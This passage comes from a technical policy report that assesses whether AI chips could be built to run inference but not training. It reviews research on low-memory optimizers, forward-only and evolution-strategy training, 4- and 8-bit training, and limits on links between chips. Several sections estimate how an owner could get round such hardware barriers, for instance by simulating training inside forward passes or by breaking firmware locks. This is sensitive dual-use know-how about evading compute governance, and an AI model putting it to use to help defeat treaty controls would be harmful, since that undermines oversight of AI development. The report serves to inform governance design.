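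To keep TinT small, Panigrahi and colleagues ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores. For normalization, a step that rescales each token's numbers, they ran the forward calculation on two slightly different inputs and estimated the derivative from the difference between the outputs. An owner could use the same method on a chip whose normalization circuit can only run the forward calculation.

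These shortcuts did little harm. On seven text-classification tasks without worked examples, the inner model, OPT-125M, averaged 68.6% accuracy on its own, 72.0% inside TinT and 73.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues also calculated how large TinT would have to be for bigger inner models:

| Weights in the inner model | Weights in TinT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
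| 350 million | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

These constructions need specially chosen weights, so they don't show that an ordinary language model will train another model on request. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) calculated that von Oswald and colleagues' construction, at the width of LLaMA-7B, would make more than 99.99% of the query and key weights zero, whereas the real model has far fewer weights near zero. They also found that the order of the examples affects LLaMA's answers, though it would not affect a training step that averages over all the examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent in real models is still an open hypothesis. Restricting a chip to approved models would therefore probably prevent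 training by this method, which would remain possible on a chip that accepts any weights.

The special weights need not change once chosen. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that one fixed transformer can imitate a class of networks whose weights are written in the prompt. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives explicit weights that let a transformer run simple programs, like a general-purpose computer. In principle, then, a chip that runs any transformer on any prompt can also train, so restricting it to forward passes cannot make training physically impossible.

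The proofs don't establish how much computation such training would take. By the rule of two operations per weight, TinT needs at least 44 billion operations per token to train the 2.7-billion-weight model, compared with 16 billion for training it directly. The true figure is higher because the rule leaves out comparing tokens in attention, and TinT must also process the tokens that carry the inner model's weights. Each further training step adds layers, and Panigrahi and colleagues stopped at three because more would have been too demanding to run.

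For a long run, the owner would have to copy the updated inner weights out after each pass and put them into the next prompt. Research on transformers that output the weights they learn is still limited to very simple models, such as the linear classifiers in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). If TinT's ratio of about eight held for Llama 405B, the simulator would have more than 3 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they would need about 6.5 TB of memory, as much as the standard training state that the simulation was meant to avoid.

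## Experiments that train with little more memory than inference

Standard training of Llama 405B takes about eight times as much memory as the 16-bit weights alone. Researchers have trained models with almost none of the extra memory, and in some experiments without a backward pass. Most of them wanted to train larger models on the hardware they had, but their results also show how much a chip could lack and still be usable for training.

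### Optimizers that keep less state

Adam's two running averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes per weight, and the simplest way to save memory is to store them less precisely. *BReD* (2026) describes a method that stores each number in 4 bits instead of 32. A model with 120 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, learned almost as well with this method as with full-precision averages. Storing the averages in 3 bits made the model worse, and training with 2 bits failed. The 4-bit method also slowed training by 5 to 16%. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested 16-bit and 8-bit averages on models of up to a billion weights, and got better results by resetting the averages from time to time.

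Other optimizers store fewer numbers than Adam. *AdamS* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) drops the average of squared gradients and estimates it from the average of gradients and the current gradient. Adafactor, an older method, stores only one number for each row and each column of a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it stores 8,192 numbers, compared with Adam's 33.6 million.

Plain gradient descent, which subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, keeps no averages. Many researchers thought it too slow for language models, but Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that this depends on the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes between updates. They trained a 30-million-weight model with four optimizers and batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. With one sequence per batch, all four did about equally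 well, and the gap between them widened as the batches grew. They attribute this to larger batches leaving fewer updates for the same amount of text, so that each update has to be larger. A large update requires predicting how the error behaves far from the current weights, which takes a more sophisticated optimizer.

Plain gradient descent on single sequences matched Adam on batches of 512 in training a model with 1.3 billion weights. The comparison somewhat favoured plain gradient descent, because Marek and colleagues tried four step sizes for it but used published settings for Adam. When they tuned both on a model with 124 million weights, plain gradient descent did slightly worse than Adam.

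Small batches also save memory, because the software can discard each gradient as soon as it has applied it. The software can also drop the master copy of the weights if the chip rounds each new weight up or down at random, with odds that preserve small updates on average. Marek and colleagues used this kind of rounding with Adafactor to fine-tune all the weights of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems. This took about as much memory as LoRA, roughly 2 bytes per weight.

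The experiments used much smaller models than Llama 405B, but the same savings would reduce its training state as follows, not counting activations.

| Method | Bytes per weight | Total for Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 16 | 6.5 TB |
| One 32-bit average instead of two | 12 | 4.9 TB |
| Two 4-bit averages | 9 | 3.6 TB |
| Plain gradient descent with no master copy and no stored gradients | 2 | 0.8 TB |

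With full recomputation, activations and one layer's gradients would add about 45 GB to the last figure, bringing the total to roughly 855 GB. That would fit on the 16 H100s that the draft treaty lets people keep outside monitored facilities. With standard Adam, the same chips could train a model of at most about 80 billion weights, even before counting activations. At 40% of their top speed, the 16 chips would take about 14 hours to fine-tune all of Llama 405B on 100 million tokens.

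Small batches are much less useful for pre-training a large model, because they limit how many chips can share the work. Marek and colleagues estimate that a chip needs at least several hundred tokens per batch to stay busy. If each batch were a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 16 chips could work on it efficiently, and they would need nearly 190 years to pre-train Llama 405B. Large clusters therefore use batches of millions of tokens, where Adam's averages help most. These clusters also have ample memory for the averages, since 16,384 H100s have about 200 times as much as Llama 405B's standard training state needs. Even so, some researchers are looking for optimizers that need no averages. *Gradient Multi-Normalization for Stateless and Scalable LLM Training* (2025) describes one of these, SWAN, as processing each gradient before applying it.

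### Training with forward passes alone

All of these optimizers need a gradient from a backward pass. A chip that can only run the model forward can estimate the gradient by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the error changes. Changing one weight at a time would take billions of passes, so forward-only methods change all the weights at once, in a random direction.

Suppose a model has the weights (2, 1) and the input is (1, 2). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. The software draws a random vector, for example (1, −1), and then does the following:

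1. It adds a tenth of the vector to the weights, which gives (2.1, 0.9). The output is 3.9 and the error is 1.21.
2. It subtracts a tenth of the vector from the original weights, which gives (1.9, 1.1). The output is 4.1 and the error is 0.81.
3. It divides the difference between the errors, 0.4, by the 0.2 that separates the two nudges. The result, 2, is the slope of the error along the vector.
4. It multiplies the vector by this slope and by a step size of 0.05, and subtracts the result from the original weights. They become (1.9, 1.1), and the error falls from 1 to 0.81.

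A backward pass would have found the exact gradient, (−2, −4). With the same step size, the weights would have become (2.1, 1.2) and the error would have fallen to 0.25. The random vector, (1, −1), moved the first weight the wrong way. If the software had drawn (1, 1) instead, the slope would have been −6 and the estimated gradient (−6, −6). The estimate from (1, −1) was (2, −2), and the average of the two estimates is the exact gradient. The method is therefore right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

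The random vector has one entry for every weight, so storing it would double the memory needed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called MeZO. A computer generates random numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. MeZO stores only the seed and regenerates the vector each time it nudges, restores or updates the weights. Apart from a small working space, it needs no more memory than inference.

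Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on language models of up to 66 billion weights. On one GPU with 80 GB of memory, MeZO could fine-tune a 30-billion-weight model, while Adam could fine-tune only a 2.7-billion-weight one. They also compared the two by fine-tuning OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The best version of MeZO beat Adam or came within one percentage point of it on seven tasks, and fell short by 3 to 14 points on the other four.

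MeZO took 20,000 steps and Adam took 625. But on a 30-billion-weight model, each MeZO step used only about a sixtieth of the GPU time of an Adam step, so the whole run took half as many GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the software. Their Adam runs also did not save memory by recomputing activations. Compared with plain gradient descent using every available memory saving, a forward-only method would reduce the memory for Llama 405B by only about 5%. Forward-only methods matter for hardware barriers because they work on a chip that cannot run a backward pass.

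*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) improved on MeZO by averaging over many random vectors before each update. The method also gives less weight to vectors along which the slope of the error changes quickly, because a full step along them could overshoot. On a test of classifying text as positive or negative, OPT-13B reached 94.5% accuracy after 70 updates with this method, compared with 91.4% with MeZO and 92.0% with Adam.

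The forward-only method needed about 190 times as much arithmetic as Adam to achieve this improvement. It used 179,000 forward passes on batches of 16 examples, or about 2.9 million passes on single examples. Adam went through 1,000 examples five times, which takes about as much arithmetic as 15,000 single-example forward passes. But the job was small enough that one H100 running at 40% of its top speed could finish the forward-only run in about five hours, even with examples 100 tokens long.

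### Evolution strategies on large models

Evolution strategies are forward-only methods that use scores instead of errors. The software makes slightly different copies of the model, scores each on a task, and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored above average. The score can be anything a program can compute, such as the share of problems solved, so these methods are an alternative to reinforcement learning.

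*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights using populations of only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller networks. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, raised it to about 55%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 17.9 with PPO and 21.4 with GRPO. Every method evaluated the same number of training samples.

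*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises these experiments for relying mostly on one dataset and for not thoroughly analysing how models deteriorate during long training. It finds that the method makes models forget earlier abilities. This would be a problem for someone building a general-purpose assistant, but less of one for someone who wanted a model for one dangerous task.

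A population is slow to run on a GPU if every copy has its own full set of weights, because the chip must fetch each set from memory and does little arithmetic with it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) solves this with EGGROLL, a method in which each copy differs from the original by the product of two thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. The chip multiplies the inputs by the shared weights in one large operation and adds a small correction for each copy. Companies that serve many customers' adapters on one model already run this kind of computation. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of pure inference.

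The thin tables raise the variance of the estimate for a matrix of this size by only about 0.1%, according to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026).

Sarkar and colleagues mostly fine-tuned RWKV-7 models, which have no growing KV cache and so leave more memory for the population. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, they raised a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. They could not run GRPO for comparison because Adam's state took too much memory. Even when they use little more memory than inference, evolution strategies often need substantial GPU time, which means a long wait for anyone with few chips (*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

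### Why the noise grows, and why fine-tuning escapes much of it

Each pair of forward passes yields a single number, the slope along one random vector, while the gradient has a number for every weight. For a model with *d* weights and an average over *n* random vectors, the expected squared error of the estimate, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is

(*d* − 1) / *n*

In the example with two weights and one vector, this ratio is 1, so the error is as large as the gradient. For Llama 405B with one vector, it is about 405 billion. The owner can compensate by taking much smaller steps or by averaging over more vectors. Reducing the ratio to 1 for Llama 405B would take 405 billion vectors and 810 billion forward passes for every update. An ordinary update takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes on the same batch, so this update would take about 270 billion times as much.

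Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the arithmetic needed for an update grows with the square of the model's size. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many vectors to keep the noise down, and each forward pass takes ten times as much arithmetic.

Fine-tuning does much better than this formula suggests. MeZO successfully fine-tuned a model with 66 billion weights using one random vector per step, and Malladi and colleagues found that training only a small adapter, with far fewer weights, was not much faster. They reason that in a pre-trained model the error curves sharply in only a few directions. If so, noise in the flat directions would do little harm, and the slowdown would depend on the number of sharp directions instead of the number of weights. They could not check this directly because the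 measurement takes too much computation for a large model, but they cite earlier research in which fine-tuning succeeded while varying fewer than 200 numbers. The task also has to resemble what the model learned in pre-training. MeZO failed unless Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a text prompt.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, studied how a population of 30 copies of a model can tune billions of weights. In their analysis, the part of an update that follows the gradient has a fixed expected length, and the random part is longer by a factor of √((*d* − 1)/*n*), where *n* is now the population size. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, this factor is about 15,000. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles and found that, from partway through training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the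 model they were copied from, even though that model kept improving.

Their explanation is that random vectors with billions of entries all have nearly the same length. The nudges therefore do similar amounts of general damage, and the remaining differences in score show which ones point partly in a useful direction. Averaging keeps the useful part and cancels much of the rest. With the settings in these runs, an update moved the weights only about a tenth as far as a single nudge, so it did much less damage. Moving towards only the best copy also worked, but not as well.

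Larger models do not necessarily need larger populations. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving with 32 and 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave similar results.

### How far forward-only pre-training has got

Pre-training starts from random weights, so it has no learned abilities to build on as fine-tuning does, and forward-only pre-training has so far produced only very small language models. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a recurrent network with 6 layers and a width of 256, using only integer arithmetic. With a population of 1,048,576, its predictions scored 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain gradient descent.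 A population of 2, comparable to MeZO, did much worse.

The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the ordinary run, which is more than the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want. The true penalty may be larger, because the ordinary run used plain gradient descent with batches of 16, and Adam would probably have been a stronger baseline.

In their pre-training study, Chaubard and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by splitting the model into parts. Each part trains separately on its own cluster of texts, so its gradient estimate contains no noise from the other parts' weights. A two-part model with 8.44 million weights reached 2.54 bits per byte after about 150 GPU-hours. Undivided models reached 2.89 to 3.04, and using 1,024 random vectors per update instead of 64 did not help them within the same budget. Their own version of EGGROLL reached 3.19. The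 two-part model's output layer was trained with exact gradients, computed with a simple formula, instead of forward-only estimates.

Splitting is limited because the parts cannot learn from each other's texts and each must still be large enough to predict well. Chaubard and colleagues list other attempts, including a 20-million-weight model and GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights. Llama 405B is more than 3,000 times as large as GPT-2 Small.

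Some methods avoid a backward pass through the whole network without using random nudges. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) describes one, Forward-Forward, which trains each layer separately to tell real data from corrupted data by the size of the layer's activations. No gradient passes between layers, but each layer still needs a gradient for its own weights, so the chip must either multiply two matrices produced at run time or use a substitute.

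### What a missing backward pass would cost

A shortage of memory or a missing backward pass would do little to stop someone from fine-tuning a published model for a narrow task. Under the same assumptions, the Adam run on OPT-13B would take one H100 less than two minutes, so a 190-fold penalty would lengthen it to several hours. Stretching it to a year would take a penalty of about 300,000.

The forward-only experiments mostly cover tasks close to what the models could already do, such as judging the tone of a sentence or solving mathematics problems. They don't show that these methods could teach a model a large body of new knowledge. Training on trillions more tokens would be more like pre-training, and the noise might again make it impractical.

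For frontier pre-training, the memory saved by these methods hardly matters, since a large cluster can hold the standard training state many times over. If developers had to rely on forward-only training, its cost would be a severe barrier. The penalty was already about 180-fold for a tiny model, and theory suggests it would grow with model size, although a better method could reduce it.

However, the owner of a large cluster would use forward-only training only if no faster method worked. On a chip with rewritable weights and a separate engine for attention, computing exact gradients on that engine might make training only about 17 times slower. To impose the much larger slowdown of forward-only training, a manufacturer would have to keep the owner from using the multipliers directly, for example with firmware that accepts a model and a prompt and returns only the output. Anyone who broke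 that lock could compute exact gradients again.

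## Experiments that train with low-precision arithmetic

A manufacturer could make a chip's arithmetic too coarse for training without changing its memory or its support for the backward pass. Companies often run finished models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but developers long used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers to train them. If training needs the extra precision, a chip without it could run models but not train them.

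### How chips store numbers

Most AI chips use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, a few bits called the exponent set the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers, and more mantissa bits make the steps between them finer. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the formats on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include these:

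| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step just above 1 | Smallest number at full precision | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | about 10⁻³⁸ | about 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | about 10⁻³⁸ | about 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

FP4 can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A format this coarse needs block scaling, in which neighbouring numbers share a scale factor. For example, dividing 0.0011, 0.0024 and −0.006 by 0.001 gives 1.1, 2.4 and −6, which round to 1, 2 and −6, and the chip stores these together with the scale. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. A single large number can cause smaller numbers in its block to round to zero. If the third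 number were −0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, and the other two would be stored as zero.

### Why training seemed to need more bits

In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so if an update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should double the weight, but they leave it unchanged. Standard training prevents this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

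Marek and colleagues trained without a master copy of the weights by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. It rounds 1.001 up to 1.0078 about 13% of the time and down to 1 otherwise, so the average is still 1.001. In pre-training with this method, 16-bit weights performed nearly as well as 32-bit ones, even with the smallest batches. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025), 16-bit training with stochastic rounding outperformed the usual mixture of 16 and 32 bits on models of up to 7 billion weights.

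Small updates are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, which typically uses small steps. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) found that even with a 32-bit master copy, several updates may have to build up before the 16-bit working copy changes. Learning was therefore slower in BF16 than in FP16, which is more precise. Using stochastic rounding for the working copy closed the gap.

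Gradients can also be too small to store in FP16, which rounds a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), which helped make 16-bit training standard, avoided this by multiplying the error by a large number before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor. It then divided the gradients by that number before the update. BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, so it doesn't need this step.

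The third difficulty is adding up long lists of numbers. If a BF16 accumulator adds 4,096 ones one at a time, it stops at 256, because the next number it can hold is 258 and 257 rounds back down. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (Blumenfeld, Hubara and Soudry, 2024) calls this loss of small terms swamping. Adding the numbers in groups can prevent it. If the same accumulator adds the ones in 64 groups of 64 and then adds the 64 totals, it reaches 4,096. The paper describes earlier work that used such groups, along with stochastic rounding, to train image-recognition networks with 16-bit accumulators.

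Inference also involves long sums, but a rounding error there affects only one answer. In training, a rounding error changes the weights, and every later step starts from those weights.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek-V3 showed that a large language model can be trained with 8-bit arithmetic. Most of its layers used FP8 inputs for the matrix products in both the forward and backward passes. Before the main run, DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the smaller models' loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stayed within 0.25% of the loss of models trained in BF16.

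DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100, and found that the chip's accumulators kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved each partial sum to a 32-bit register in the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units after every 128 products, and added the partial sums there. This took little extra time, because the multipliers could work on another sum during the move.

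The H800 is therefore a real example of a chip whose accumulators were narrow enough to hinder training, but a nontrivial change in software got round them. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to write custom code if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for 32-bit accumulators, or for accumulators with adjustable precision. Nvidia's next generation has wider accumulators. Khattak and Mikaitis measured 13 bits after the binary point in the H100's FP8 sums and 25 in the B200's.

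### Training with 4-bit numbers

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens with mostly 4-bit matrix products. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. It averaged 56.7% on programming tests, against 59.5% for the FP8 model, though Nvidia suspects noise in the tests explains the difference. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

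The method rounds gradients stochastically and reduces large outliers by mixing numbers before rounding them. For example, it can replace the pair (6, 0) with the sum and difference of the two numbers, each divided by √2, which gives (4.24, 4.24). Applying the same mixing to both inputs of a matrix product leaves the exact result unchanged but narrows the range of values each block has to store. Nvidia also found that training failed if every layer used 4 bits.

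By mid-2026, Nvidia had used this method on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of which are used per token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in BF16 for comparison. The loss with 4-bit training was on average less than 0.4% higher than with BF16. The copies had already been trained in 4-bit on trillions of tokens, so a comparison with a model trained in BF16 from the start might have shown a larger gap.

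The Nemotron run also needed 32-bit arithmetic for some sums. To save time, Nvidia had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. At about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise. Some of the gradients came from an extra task, predicting tokens further ahead, and were so small that 16-bit addition lost them. Nvidia went back to an earlier copy of the model and to 32-bit sums, and training became stable again. The loss rose a second time at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia could not determine why. Switching the 4-bit products to BF16 did not help, which suggests that they were not the cause.

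In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best features of several methods and trained models with 8 and 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The final losses were less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those in BF16, respectively. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are poor evidence that a method will keep working in longer runs.

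That is a reason for caution about the results in *Full-Stack FP4*, where Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) went further in removing wide numbers. They used 4 bits in every layer, stored Adam's averages in about 4 or 5 bits, and kept only a 16-bit master copy of the weights. Their 3-billion-weight model finished with a loss 0.838% above that of the BF16 version, but they trained it on only 64 billion tokens and simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips.

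All four methods kept some of the work at 16 or 32 bits:

| Method | Steps at higher precision | Stored at higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | Attention, normalization, embeddings, output layer, choice of which weights to use | Master weights and gradients (32-bit), Adam's averages (16-bit) |
| Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model (4-bit) | 16% of the large matrix layers, attention, normalization, embeddings, output layer | Master weights, gradients and Adam's averages (32-bit) |
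| Nemotron 3 Ultra (4-bit) | The last 15% of the network, embeddings, the matrix products around attention, some smaller parts | Gradient sums (32-bit) |
| Full-Stack FP4 (4-bit) | A small part of each large weight matrix, the most sensitive products in attention | Master weights (16-bit) |

Modest amounts of extra computation could make up for these loss gaps. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11%. At that rate, a developer could make up for a 0.4% gap with about 8% more computation, and for a 1.2% gap with about 27% more. Since recent chips multiply 4-bit numbers several times as fast as 16-bit ones, low precision will often make training cheaper overall. Google advertises native 4-bit arithmetic as an advance of its pre-training chip, TPU 8t (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

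### What a manufacturer could remove

A chip without 16-bit multipliers could still do the steps that need 16-bit precision, because software can build wide products from narrow ones. This works like long multiplication, where 23 × 14 becomes 20 × 10 + 20 × 4 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 4. A BF16 number has eight significant bits, including a leading 1 that the chip does not store. Software can split these into two four-bit halves that each fit in FP8, so one wide product takes four narrow ones. If 15% of a model's matrix arithmetic needed 16 bits, the whole job would take 0.85 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.45 times as many multiplications as a run entirely in FP8. With FP4 multipliers, which handle two significant bits, each wide product would take 16 narrow ones, and the total would be 3.25 times that of a run entirely in FP4.

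Software also has to add these narrow products accurately. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) describes a related method that produces 64-bit results on 4- to 8-bit multipliers. The method needs accumulators that can add whole numbers up to about 17 million without rounding, so it would give wrong answers with the H100's FP8 accumulators. Adding fewer products at a time would reduce the problem. The product of two 4-bit halves is at most 225, so a 14-bit accumulator can add 72 of them exactly before software has to move the total elsewhere.

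Removing wide multipliers harms inference more when the remaining formats are shorter. In *MIAO*, Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Before they narrowed the accumulators, converting Llama 3.1 8B to an 8-bit format raised perplexity by about 1%, and converting it to a simple 4-bit format raised it by about 27%. More careful 4-bit conversion does much less harm. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 4-bit and BF16 versions of one model both solved 52.2% of a set of programming problems. On tasks in a computer terminal, the 4-bit version scored 22.1%, compared with 24.4% for the BF16 version.

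Narrow accumulators would appeal to makers of inference chips for commercial reasons. Accumulation took up more than half the area of the multiplying units in Wong and colleagues' baseline designs. *A2Q+* (2024) cites an extreme case, with multipliers for 3-bit and 1-bit numbers, in which 32-bit accumulation took up 90% of the area and nearly 75% of the power. On a small language model, Wong and colleagues found that cutting the accumulator's mantissa from 7 bits to 5 raised perplexity by about 0.05%, while cutting the mantissa to 3 bits raised perplexity by 2.2%, and to 2 bits by 8.4%. But these accumulators added only 16 products at a time, and a BF16 accumulator combined the results.

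Narrowing every accumulator would do more harm. Blumenfeld and colleagues simulated 12-bit accumulators on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and achieved 76.4% accuracy, compared with 76.8% at full precision. They had to fine-tune the network for the narrow accumulators, because switching to them without fine-tuning can severely reduce accuracy. Owners of inference-only chips would need someone else to fine-tune each new model this way.

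Imprecise accumulation causes the most error in long conversations, because attention adds up a product for every earlier token. vLLM, a project that develops software for serving language models, tested 8-bit attention on chips of the H100's generation by asking a model to find a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens. Imprecise accumulation cut accuracy from 91% to 13%. The remedy, like DeepSeek's, was to add partial sums in a wider register. *SageAttention2* had used it for attention in 2024.

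Long-context attention leaves little room for a barrier based on narrow accumulators. A sum over 128,000 tokens is much longer than the sums of 8,192 products that give Llama 405B's weight gradients for one training sequence. Gradients may need more accuracy because their positive and negative terms partly cancel. But if a chip can add long sums accurately enough for attention, whether with wide accumulators or by moving partial sums, an owner who controls the software can use the same circuits for training. Slowing down wide accumulation would not change this much. Nvidia's consumer graphics cards already run some 16-bit products at half speed when they accumulate in 32 bits, which at most doubles the time.

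The manufacturer could also remove the general-purpose vector units, where DeepSeek added its partial sums. Inference uses these units for softmax, normalization and conversion between number formats. Fixed circuits could perform these operations instead, but the matrix multipliers would then need their own wide accumulators to handle long conversations, and training could use those accumulators too.

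An owner could run the weight update on the server's CPUs, which have 32-bit arithmetic. With Meta's batches of 16 million tokens, each update takes about 96 million operations per weight for the forward and backward passes and about a dozen per weight for Adam. The CPUs could also add up the gradients, although moving them off the chip after every few sequences might take longer than the additions.

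Low precision therefore doesn't physically prevent training on a chip that can run current language models and whose owner can program the multipliers. All the experiments used chips with wide arithmetic, so they don't prove that training would work on a chip without it, but such a chip would also run inference poorly. Removing only the wide multipliers would at most make training slightly more expensive, by a factor of about three in the 4-bit example, compared with the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want.

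## Gradient traffic between chips, and training over slow links

Limits on memory, circuits and precision all apply inside a chip. A regulator could also limit the links between chips, without changing the chips themselves. Text is so much smaller than gradients that a link could be fast enough for inference but far too slow for training.

### What chips send to each other

Developers divide a training run among chips in three main ways, which they usually combine.

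In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients before every update. For Llama 405B, each group sends 812 GB of 16-bit gradients and receives 812 GB of averages, no matter how many examples it has processed.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. A group sends its last layer's activations to the group that holds the next layers, and gradients return by the same route in the backward pass. For Llama 405B, this means sending 16,384 numbers, or 33 KB, per token in each direction.

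Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so every chip computes part of every result. The chips usually have to combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For a model with 126 layers, that is 504 exchanges per token, compared with two for a pipeline boundary.

Developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Links within a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers carry tens. Tensor parallelism therefore stays within a server, and the other two methods run between servers. Developers can also change this arrangement when links are slow. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism because its chips had slower links within each server.

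### The gap between gradients and text

Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow a connection would have to be to obstruct training. They suppose a data centre arranges its chips in pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and one slow connection to everything outside. For most of Llama 405B's pre-training, each copy of the model also occupied 128 H100s.

Such a pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens in about 6.2 seconds. Exchanging 812 GB of gradients in that time requires 131 GB per second in each direction.

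Inference needs far less bandwidth. Meta found that 16 H100s could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so Scher and Thiergart assume that 128 could read 40,000. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. The pod therefore needs to receive about 85 KB per second. It writes replies more slowly, so it sends only about 17 KB per second. Gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times as large as the incoming text.

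Developers can shrink that traffic. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction by assuming that pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which leaves 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. As an illustration, they set the limit at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB per second, in each direction. This leaves room for the 85 KB of text but is about a hundredth of what training needs even after that reduction, so training would take about 100 times as long.

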